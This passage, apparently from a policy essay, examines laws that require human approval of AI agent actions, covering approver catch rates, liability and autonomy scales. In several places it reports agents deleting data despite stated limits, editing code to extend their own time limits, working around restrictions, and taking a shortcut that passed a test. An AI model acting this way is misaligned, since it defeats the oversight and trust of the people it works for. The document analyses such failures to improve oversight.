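| Refuses 18 at random | 8.3% | 1.5 on average | 16.5 on average |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The clerk who decides at random meets the quota but blocks about 11 legitimate actions for every harmful one. The deployer could also meet the quota without blocking any customers by having the agent submit a few absurd payments each day for the clerk to refuse.

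**Workload.** An inspector can multiply the number of requests by the time a proper check takes and compare the result with the hours available. At two minutes each, the shop's 218 requests would fill one employee's day. An inspector could have detected robo-signing this way without any evidence about what Stephan was thinking. A deployer could make the workload look lighter by bundling 50 refunds into one request or listing approvers who never work, so inspectors should count approved actions rather than clicks and use the log to see who approved them.

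The log should let an inspector see the same screen as the approver. One way to test that screen is to show it to someone competent who has never seen the case and ask whether they can find the problem. If they can't, the approver probably couldn't either, however hard they tried. This test is better than a simple checklist, which a deployer might pass by attaching a 40-page record that nobody has time to read.

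A job description may give an approver the power to refuse, while the manager punishes anyone who uses it. Inspectors can check whether managers overruled past refusals, whether the agent resubmitted refused actions until somebody approved them, and whether approvers received worse performance reviews if they refused more often. Inspectors should also interview approvers in private, especially if there are hardly any refusals to examine.

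### 60 planted requests

These measures are all indirect. An inspector can measure an approver's catch rate more directly by planting harmful requests among the real ones and counting how many the approver refuses. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. At the shop, an inspector could submit a request for a payment to an account number that differs from the one in the supplier's contract. The payment system must recognise the test request and discard it if the clerk approves it.

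Suppose the inspector plants 60 requests and the clerk refuses 30. The measured catch rate is 50 per cent, but luck affects any result from only 60 tests. The usual approximation for the margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the measured catch rate and *n* is the number of tests. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 60, the margin is about 13 percentage points, so the clerk's true catch rate is probably between 37 and 63 per cent. That is precise enough to distinguish this clerk from one who catches 14 per cent, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, or 90 per cent, but not to rank two clerks who score 45 and 55.

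| Planted requests | Refused | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | About half | 25 points |
| 60 | Half | 13 points |
| 96 | Half | 10 points |
| 384 | Half | 5 points |

If the 60 tests are split evenly among payments, refunds, emails and stock changes, the 15 tests of each type give a result too imprecise to be much use. At one planted request per working day, 60 tests take about three months. An inspector could plant all 60 in a day, but the clerk would then see far more harmful requests than usual and might become more alert, as people do when searching for common targets.

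A legal pass mark needs to allow for chance. Suppose the law requires a clerk to refuse at least 30 of 60 test requests that should be refused. A clerk who catches 40 per cent of such requests in the long run would pass about 7 per cent of the time, and one who catches 60 per cent would fail about 4 per cent of the time. A clerk who catches exactly 50 per cent would pass only slightly more than half the time. A regulator could reasonably respond to a narrow failure with more tests before imposing a fine.

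The tests must also include harmless requests, because otherwise a clerk who refuses everything would score 100 per cent. The shop can use ordinary requests for this, if somebody later checks whether the refused ones were harmful.

Deployers can raise their scores without improving their approvers. They can plant obvious fakes, such as a payment of $999,999 to "Test Company", warn staff which week the tests will come, or give the work to their best clerk until the inspector leaves. Even without cheating, staff may learn to recognise the fakes. Training staff on the test examples makes this worse, because a clerk may memorise them instead of learning how to check an account number. An inspector could prevent most of this by writing the tests, basing them on recent real incidents, and sending them through the agent's normal channel at unpredictable times.

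A poor score also doesn't show who is at fault. The clerk may have been careless, or the screen may have left out the account number. If several conscientious clerks fail the same test, the regulator should order the deployer to change the screen or the workload.

A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of planted requests may still have approved a particular worker's dismissal without properly reviewing it. If the worker challenges the dismissal, the court needs the record of that decision: what was on the screen, which documents the reviewer opened, how long the review took and what reasons the reviewer gave at the time.

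## Who must approve, and who answers for an approved mistake?

An approval law has to specify whose approval counts. California's SB 833 would have let any human approve, SB 1011 as introduced required a licensed engineer for engineering decisions, and China's Opinions leave approval to the user. The choice affects how likely the approver is to notice a mistake and who is harmed if they miss it.

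### Four possible approvers

| Approver | Usually knows | Often doesn't know | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, who gives the agent its task | What they wanted the agent to do | How the action affects other people | Themselves |
| An employee of the deployer | The organisation's suppliers, customers and procedures | A customer's personal circumstances | The deployer |
| A qualified professional, such as a doctor or engineer | What can go wrong in their field | Whether the AI system had complete information | The patient or the public, as well as the employer |
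| The person whom the action affects | Their own circumstances | The deployer's reasons and other people's interests | Themselves |

Users are good at approving actions when they would bear the loss themselves, such as when a personal AI assistant buys them a plane ticket, but they are worse at protecting others. For example, someone planning a party might let an agent send the guests' home addresses to a caterer without considering whether the guests would mind.

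The shop's finance clerk likewise has less reason to worry about an email that discloses a customer's address than about a payment to a fraudster. A doctor or engineer has professional duties beyond those to their employer and can lose their licence. But professionals are expensive, and their training doesn't help if the screen omits the relevant facts.

The customer would notice the wrong address at once. But a job applicant would be unlikely to approve their own rejection, and a fraudster would approve a refund to their own card. Approval by the affected person therefore suits actions that need that person's consent, such as sharing medical records. A right to object works better for decisions that must sometimes go against the person affected.

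A law can also require more than one approver, preferably ones who know different things. Two clerks looking at the same false invoice may make the same mistake. If a supplier's bank details change, calling the supplier on the number already on file would be a better second check, since the supplier knows its own account number.

### The moral crumple zone

Approvers may take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

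One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. The operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged filter, and the automated system had the water-level reading that the operators lacked. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

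Operators don't always take the blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, sometimes indicated that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and technicians then gave patients another. Lawsuits and press reports blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was partly because investigators had already spent months on the cause when the accidents became public. A saved copy of the screen would help protect an approver from blame, because it could show immediately that a crucial fact was missing.

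Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but criminal law can also focus on the nearest human. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off in that mode. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault for streaming a television show, but Uber had designed a system that relied on one bored person to stay alert.

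An approval law could produce the same result by design. Elish points out that an autopilot meets US certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, if a law requires only that software display a request and wait, the software complies even when a clerk approves a fraudulent payment.

If the shop's clerk saw 18 harmful actions a day and caught 13.6 per cent of them, the same share as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the clerk would approve almost 3,900 harmful actions over 250 working days. Even a clerk who caught 90 per cent would approve 450. An employer that treated each of these approvals as personal carelessness would soon be unable to keep the job filled.

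### What is the human there to do?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable and helping agencies and vendors avoid accountability. An agency can buy a poor system, assign an employee to oversee it and then blame that employee for its mistakes. Green would require the agency to show beforehand that its form of oversight works, and then to submit that evidence for public review.

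The experiments on approval support part of this argument. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, but reviewers in another study who saw clear explanations did much better. Together, these results make Green's demand for evidence more convincing than a general claim that people can't oversee an agent. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because an agency might have bought the same system without any human oversight.

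In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price distinguish several roles a human might serve, including correcting errors, acting as a backstop in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility, and slowing the process down. A clerk who misses most fraudulent refunds could still explain a refused refund to an upset customer, so a law that relies on the clerk to catch fraud should require a test of how well the clerk catches it.

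Legislators often skip this step. They notice that an algorithm does something badly and add a human to fix it, although the combination may have new problems. Crootof and colleagues call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", and recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system. For the shop, this would mean checking the clerk's screen and workload as well as the clerk.

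### The case for a named approver

A named approver can be useful even if they miss many mistakes. The approval creates a record, gives the approver a reason to take care and gives investigators someone to question. In the robo-signing scandal, lawyers could question Jeffrey Stephan because his name was on the affidavits, and his testimony helped expose how his employer produced them. If software had issued the documents without a signature, the lawyers would have had to work out whom to question.

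Some evidence suggests that accountability makes people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer automation-bias errors in a simulated flight task when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But in a 1998 study of professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, accountability imposed from outside made little difference. Pilots who felt personally accountable were more likely to check the automation, and an employer can't create that feeling just by putting a name in a log.

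The argument holds when the approver has the time, information and authority to make a real decision, as the tests of meaningful involvement require. The employer must also judge how well the approver checked requests, rather than punish every bad outcome. A clerk who gets into trouble for each harmful approval but never for a needless refusal will learn to refuse almost everything. If the clerk has ten seconds per request and can't see the account number, recording the clerk's name in the log mainly helps investigators assign blame.

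### When does a click count as authorisation?

In contract law, a click can generally bind people to terms they haven't read. US courts ask whether they had reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and clearly showed that they agreed. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to enforce terms that users could find only by scrolling past a download button. A court applying this reasoning to approvals might hold that a clerk who saw only a supplier's name did not approve an account number hidden in a menu.

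A click obtained by deceit can also count as authorisation. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), fraudsters had tricked a customer into sending £700,000 abroad. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank had no duty to refuse her instructions, because she had authorised the payments herself. Since October 2024, however, British payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers deceived into making domestic transfers, up to £85,000, unless the customer was grossly negligent. These customers' approvals are still valid, but they no longer bear the whole loss. A law on agents could likewise decide whether an approval is valid separately from who bears the loss.

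The law should also separate the shop's duty to its supplier from its compliance with the approval requirement. If the shop's clerk clicked "always allow" in March, the supplier may be entitled to keep a payment that the agent makes in June. A legislature could still decide that nobody approved the June payment and fine the shop. If the supplier also had to return the money, suppliers would have to investigate the shop's internal approvals before they could safely accept a payment.

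### Mistakes in contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviews the terms. It calls such software an "electronic agent". If a shop's agent orders 5,000 teapots instead of 50, the shop can't escape the contract merely because nobody approved the order.

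The Act protects an individual who makes a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Suppose a customer types 1,000 instead of 10 and the shop's agent accepts the order. The customer can cancel if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must also notify the shop promptly, return the goods as instructed and not have benefited from them.

A customer who sees a confirmation screen loses this remedy because the screen gives them a chance to correct the number. They can still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, but it is usually harder to use. Losing the remedy makes sense for a person placing one order. But if people routinely approve dozens of an agent's requests without reading them, each confirmation would move the risk to them without making mistakes much rarer. The rule also doesn't clearly cover an error by the customer's own agent,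 since it refers to an error made by an individual.

An approver's knowledge can matter as well. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a software fault led a cryptocurrency exchange to execute trades at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed them and argued that the contracts were void for mistake. No person had made the individual trades, so Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer of the other party's trading software had known, and it rejected the argument. If a person had approved the trades after seeing the price, a court would probably have considered that person's knowledge too. A company that adds an approver can therefore find it harder to deny knowing about an obvious mistake.

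### When the request was misleading or incomplete

If the agent falsely tells the shop's clerk that it has checked a supplier's terms, the clerk's approval may still bind the shop. Under general US contract principles, a person misled by someone outside the deal can often cancel it, but not if the other side relied on the deal in good faith. A court might instead treat the agent's false statement as the shop's internal error. An innocent supplier that has already shipped the teapots could therefore insist on payment.

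An employer usually has to compensate outsiders for its employees' careless mistakes at work, so the clerk mainly risks discipline or dismissal. That risk should depend on what the clerk could have discovered. The clerk has little excuse if the screen highlighted a mismatch between two account numbers, but if the screen left out the account number, whoever designed it is at fault. Fault is harder to assign when the summary was false but the real invoice was one click away. The clerk should have opened the invoice if this was part of the job and the workload allowed it.

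Doctors face more personal risk, because patients can sue them for malpractice. The head of the Coalition for Health AI says healthcare providers remain liable in most US states when a patient is harmed while they are using an AI tool (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of heart-screening software avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). A clause like this can make a doctor's authority to disagree with the software a reason to hold only the doctor responsible.

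The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, called in November 2026 for laws to protect doctors from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the association worries doctors may be unable to verify plausible recommendations based on incomplete laboratory results or outdated diagnoses. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that UK and EU law can lead to "scapegoating", because many failures are outside the human's control. But complete immunity would also protect a doctor who ignored an obvious error. A better law would cover only errors that a competent doctor could not have found with the information and time available.

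### California's AB 2575

Khan describes California's AB 2575 as a bill to protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), was narrower. It applied to anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed an AI system that supports clinical decisions. If a patient sued them, they could not argue that a health worker's failure to override the system was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the defendant's liability.

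Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends the wrong dose and a doctor accepts it. If the superseding-cause defence succeeded, the developer would owe the patient nothing. AB 2575 would have stopped companies from shifting all the blame to health workers, but the developer could still have presented evidence that the doctor was partly at fault. A jury might then have assigned 60 per cent of the fault to the developer and 40 per cent to the doctor. The patient could also have sued the doctor for malpractice.

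AB 2575 would also have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the system or relying on it. Workers would still have had to meet professional standards and follow their employer's policies, but those policies couldn't have required them to accept the system's output. An earlier version, analysed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), would have required employers to give workers information about a system's inputs, known risks and testing. The final text dropped that duty, so workers would have been freer to disagree with the system but without the information they needed to do it well.

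The bill's supporters at National Nurses United wanted to stop companies from scapegoating the worker who used the tool. The California Hospital Association, writing for a coalition of hospitals, physicians and other healthcare groups, objected that workers could override a system without review or supervision, which might harm patients. That risk is real, since a tired nurse can dismiss a correct warning. But the final text kept professional standards in place, so the worker's authority was more limited than the association suggested.

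The Legislature passed AB 2575 on 31 August 2026, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards. Under the bill, the commissioner did not have to make a final decision on whether a worker had met those standards, but it would have been hard to decide whether an employer's stated reason was genuine without looking at the quality of the worker's care. Newsom did not discuss the liability provision in his veto message.

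On the day he vetoed AB 2575, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. California law already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. A company therefore can't blame the AI, but it can still try to put all the blame on the clinician who didn't override the AI. That argument often fails under ordinary negligence law if the clinician's mistake was foreseeable, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that such mistakes are very foreseeable.

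### The draft AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would let consumers choose their own agents to deal with online platforms that have at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). The user would have to authorise the agent expressly, in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". The agent would need separate permission to delegate its authority to another agent. The user's agent would also have to keep real-time records of its actions and make them available to the user.

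These controls apply to the agent's authority as a whole, and Goodman doesn't mention approval of each purchase. A user might authorise an agent to buy groceries for up to $150 a week, then withdraw that authority if the agent started ordering wine. The agent would also have to avoid foreseeable harm to the user and respect the user's reasonable expectations. The provider therefore couldn't defend a bad purchase just by showing that it was within the agent's authority. But if an independent body had certified the agent, the user would have to overcome a legal presumption in the provider's favour.

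Goodman doubts that developers can yet produce reliable records of why an agent acted as it did. A record of what it bought and what the user had authorised is much easier to produce, and would settle many disputes. Warner's discussion draft is less useful to people other than the user. If an agent shared party guests' addresses within its permission, the host would have the records and the power to revoke the permission, but the guests might never find out. Warner released the draft on 29 June 2026, and it had not been introduced as a bill when Goodman wrote about it in July.

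## Does requiring approval limit how autonomous an agent is?

A law that gives lighter rules to agents that need human approval is based on the assumption that the approval requirement limits their autonomy. The requirement does limit an agent in that it can stop the agent from causing certain effects alone. But the agent remains just as capable, still decides how to do the work, and can influence the person who decides whether to approve its actions.

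### The case that it does

Suppose the shop's bank won't pay a supplier until an employee confirms the payee and amount on a device that the agent can't reach. The agent can read every invoice and write a perfect payment request, but it can't move money without the employee. A much more capable agent couldn't either, because the bank would make the same check.

Most other safeguards depend on the model behaving well. Developers can train a model to be careful and test it in thousands of situations, but they can't test every situation it will meet. An approval gate outside the agent works even if the training failed or an attacker has taken control of the agent. Written instructions don't offer this protection. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* recounts that Replit's agent deleted 1,206 records of executives even though Jason Lemkin had put key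 limits in capital letters.

The argument holds only if the gate covers every way the agent could cause the effect. A shop's agent that can't pay a supplier may still be able to issue store credit, or accept an offer by email that obliges the shop to pay later. If a law put a gate only on the payment tool, the shop could lose the same money another way. But where the routes are few and known, as with bank transfers or a missile launch, people can rely on the gate without trusting the agent.

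### Two proposals that depend on human control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users hand over control. It describes five levels of agent. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the middle levels, the model chooses among functions that developers have written and, at the higher of these levels, also decides when to run them and when to stop. At the top level, the "fully autonomous" agent writes new code and runs it beyond limits that people set in advance.

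"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares the promised benefits and the risks of agents in 14 areas, including accuracy, privacy and safety. It finds no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. At the four levels below full autonomy, developers decide which code the agent can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could create a way to reach them that nobody foresaw. The paper argues for semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. It ends with the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking one warning system against another.

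The 2025 paper draws on product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and earlier research, and doesn't measure how much harm agents at each level cause. Its top level is also hard to apply to agents with approval gates. Programming agents routinely write and run new code. If a user has to approve each command before it runs, the user controls whether the code takes effect, but the model still creates it. The scale doesn't make clear whether such an agent is fully autonomous, which a legislator would need to decide.

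In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "Tool AI" as AI that lacks at least one of three properties: high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. AlphaGo, for example, beat the best human Go players but could only play Go. Aguirre would keep building tools, with more care for those that combine two of the properties, but would not build systems that combine all three.

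This proposal sets two requirements for human control of a tool. First, people must be "deeply and centrally involved" and must not delegate the key decisions. Second, when the system acts by itself, its developers must guarantee limits on what it can do, and must give a probability of failure and justify it. A clerk who approves payments might meet the first requirement, but only if the clerk really makes the decision. Aguirre worries that as AI advice keeps proving right, the human role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

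Aguirre would also count a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it work without significant human oversight. The shop's agent would probably qualify if a manager could switch off its approval gate in the settings. Under a proposal based on human control, a deployer can therefore get little or no credit for a gate that is easy to remove.

### The approver at level four of five

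The best-known autonomy scale based on the user's role puts approval close to the top. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper illustrates five levels using the same request for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | The user's role | What happens in the example |
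|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches and summarises documents |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, and they divide the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks the user for feedback on its plan and direction |
| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the sources, questions and data, and asks only for passwords and a final sign-off |
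| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or shut it down |

At level 4, the user sees the plan but the agent doesn't ask for comments on it. A level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it.

If the shop's agent needed approval only for the 20 largest payments each day and took the other 9,980 actions by itself, it would be at about level 4. If it had to consult an employee before every action, Feng and colleagues would say that it had little autonomy, however capable it was. Approval also appears at level 1, where an agent may propose actions but can't carry them out until the user agrees. An agent's level therefore depends on how much it does between requests and on who does the planning, not on whether it needs approval at all.

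They also point out that the top two levels can be equally dangerous. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another needs a user to click "approve" first. A safety test that measures only what each agent completes alone would rate the second as safer, even though one careless click removes the difference.

The answer differs on other scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five user roles, traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea vehicles. On that scale, a computer that suggests an action and carries it out if a human approves is at level 5. On the scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), an agent that decides when to hand control back to a person is at level 3, and full autonomy is level 5.

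Part of the disagreement comes from what each scale measures. Sheridan and Verplank's scale suits a single decision, such as whether to pay one invoice, and a computer that needs approval falls about halfway up it. Feng and colleagues rate an agent's work on a whole task, most of which may never go to a person for approval. They call the user a "consultant" at level 3, but another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, gives that label to the AI at level 2. A statute that exempted agents "below level 4" would be unclear unless it named the scale.

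Regulators might prefer to test an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. If the developer adds a tool, the certificate needs renewal. To find the level, a tester first runs the agent without help. If it doesn't succeed often enough, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it does. The least human involvement the agent needs determines its level.

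This test would give odd results for the shop. A job that includes a payment above $5,000 can't finish without an employee, so that one approval requirement would keep the agent out of level 5 for the job, even if it did everything else alone. An incompetent agent would also get a low rating because it needs more help, which is hard to reconcile with the framework's principle that autonomy and capability are separate.

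### Decisions before the request

An approver sees the end of a process that the agent has mostly controlled. Suppose a shop asks its agent to buy 500 teapots. The agent contacts 12 suppliers, rejects 11 and presents one payment of $18,000 for approval. It may have rejected a better offer because it misread a delivery date. The clerk who reviews the payment can refuse it, but can't tell from the request that a better offer existed. Showing the clerk three offers would help, though the agent would still choose which three.

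*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes using an AI agent as delegating discretion as well as action. The user sets a goal, and the agent makes a plan and carries it out with its tools. Mistakes can occur in both planning and execution. The report uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does.

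Researchers in a computational biology laboratory tested whether agents could analyse the movement of fruit flies. The agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked. An approver who saw only the final file would have had no reason to refuse it.

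Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent, people need to know what it can do, see what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to intervene in time. Product designers often concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work. The report quotes OpenAI's promise to users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions. Users who can't tell what they are permitting have much less control than this promise suggests.

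A complete record doesn't necessarily solve this. In one study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents had to answer a quiz question about which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, an approver would need half an hour to read them.

The fieldwork covers specialists in scientific settings, so it doesn't show how often agents take hidden shortcuts in ordinary business. Method also matters more in science than in some other work. The shop may not care if its agent uses an unusual method to find the right price, but it would care if the agent got that price by promising the supplier a year of exclusive orders.

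### A refusal closes one route

When a clerk refuses an agent's payment, the agent still has its goal, so it may correct the request, give up, or look for another way to get the goods. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. If a clerk objects to a supplier but has only a "deny" button, they can't tell the agent to stop using that supplier. The agent might then split the order or pay the supplier a deposit instead.

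Agents have bypassed limits in other settings. When experiments ran past their time limit during tests of The AI Scientist, a research agent Sakana AI introduced in 2024, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

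An approval gate still works if it covers the effect itself. If the bank requires approval for every transfer, a split order produces two requests. The danger is that an agent might reach the same effect by a route the gate doesn't cover, and a more capable agent is likely to find more of these routes. So the claim that a gate works "however capable" the agent may be is true only for the routes its designers thought of.

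### Ten harmful requests

Even a gate that covers every route depends on the person refusing harmful requests. Let *c* be the approver's catch rate, and suppose the agent makes *k* harmful requests. If each decision is independent of the others, the approver refuses two in a row with probability *c* × *c*, and all of them with probability *c* multiplied by itself *k* times. Therefore:

chance that at least one harmful request passes = 1 − cᵏ

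If an approver catches 90 per cent of the requests that should be refused, the chance of catching ten out of ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The chance of approving at least one is therefore about 65 per cent.

| Catch rate | 1 harmful request | 10 harmful requests | 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

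The catch rates in the experiments on approval were all lower than these. The shop's clerk receives 18 harmful requests a day, so even a 90 per cent catch rate would leave an 85 per cent chance of missing at least one that day. To keep the chance below 5 per cent over a year of 250 working days, the clerk could miss no more than about one harmful request in 88,000.

The sorting step makes the problem worse, because the approver can refuse only the actions it flags. If it flags 90 per cent of harmful actions and the approver refuses 90 per cent of those, together they stop 81 per cent. Over ten harmful actions, the chance that at least one goes through rises to 88 per cent.

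Catching 90 per cent of harmful actions on average is a large benefit when each harm is limited, such as a fraudulent refund of $40. It is much less reassuring when one missed action is enough to do the damage, as when an agent sends the whole customer list to an outsider. Approval reduces limited harms roughly in proportion to the catch rate, but it only delays a harm that needs one success if the attempts continue.

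The formula assumes that each decision is independent, which is often wrong. If the ten requests are identical, a clerk who recognises the first as fraud will probably recognise the rest, so the true chance that at least one passes is lower than 65 per cent. Fatigue raises it. If the catch rate starts at 90 per cent and falls by five points with each request, the chance that at least one passes is 98 per cent. An agent that adjusts each request after a refusal could also raise the chance.

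A deployer such as the shop can reduce this risk by suspending the agent the first time a clerk refuses a harmful request. The agent can then make a second harmful request only if the first was approved, so the chance that any gets through is the same as the chance that the first does, 10 per cent, no matter how many the agent would have made. But people also refuse requests for harmless reasons, such as a change of mind, and the shop couldn't stop work each time. It could give the clerk two buttons, "not this" and "this looks dangerous", and suspend the agent only when the clerk presses the second button.

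### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with an agent, they often stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code ran about 20 per cent of their sessions without any manual approval, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with about 5 per cent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from checking each action beforehand, which leaves users little need to step in, to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

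That is plausible, but users also interrupted for reasons that have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the figures don't show how many. Users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

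Interrupting an agent works better in programming than in payments. A programmer can often stop the agent, read the changed code and restore the old version. A shop clerk can't interrupt a transfer that takes effect in a second. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, and that the shift from approving actions to interrupting them might be slower or look different in other fields.

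Approval also becomes less common where it would take more work. Through the public interface, 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on complex ones. Both are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes found human involvement where there was none. Claude Code partly made up for this by pausing to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11 per cent of the pauses were to get approval or confirmation, while 35 per cent were to offer a choice between approaches.

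Anthropic concludes that laws shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its usage data only weakly support that advice, since they show what users prefer and not whether those preferences are safe. But they do show that a law modelled on new users' habits would require something many experienced users have stopped doing. The low catch rates in Anthropic's later experiment support the advice better.

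### Time, actions and money between gates

If autonomy depends on what an agent does between approvals, a legislator needs a way to measure it, and the most obvious measure is time. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the growth was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggests it came partly from users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. A certificate issued by an outside body when a model was released would not capture that change.

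Time is a poor measure of how much an agent does. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and several agents can work in parallel. Anthropic had just released a mode that produced output 2.5 times as fast, so an agent limited to ten minutes could do work that previously took 25. Under a time limit, an agent that reads catalogues for eight hours would also count as more autonomous than one that empties a bank account in two seconds.

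A limit on the number of actions avoids some of these problems, because a faster agent reaches it sooner. Only 0.8 per cent of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample seemed irreversible. If a person had to approve just those, an agent would take about 124 other actions for each one it submitted for approval. The count depends on what the software treats as one action, though, since an agent can delete 5,000 files with 5,000 commands or with one.

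Of the three measures, the value at stake is closest to what a law is meant to protect. For payments, it is the most money the agent could lose before needing a person's approval. Here are all three for the shop's agent, assuming it works 24 hours a day.

| What needs approval | Average time between requests | Average number of other actions per request | Money the agent can send without approval |
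|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment, refund and email | 22 seconds | 1.5 | None |
| Whatever the sorting step flags (218 a day) | 7 minutes | 45 | Depends on what the sorting step misses |
| Supplier payments above $5,000 (20 a day) | 72 minutes | 499 | Up to $5,000 per payment, with no limit on the total |

The last row is less safe than it looks, because an agent could make 100 payments of $4,999 and spend almost $500,000 without approval. A limit per payment therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the running total, as in EU payment law. For emails, the shop would have to limit something other than money, such as how many customers' records the agent can read before the next approval.

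Basing the approval requirement on the value at stake also separates risk from autonomy, and the two often differ. Anthropic had Claude score groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Automatic checks on whether computer systems were working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. The scores are rough and some of the calls were probably tests, but the results suggest that a law aimed only at highly autonomous agents would miss some risky work that agents do under close direction.

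### Learning to win approval

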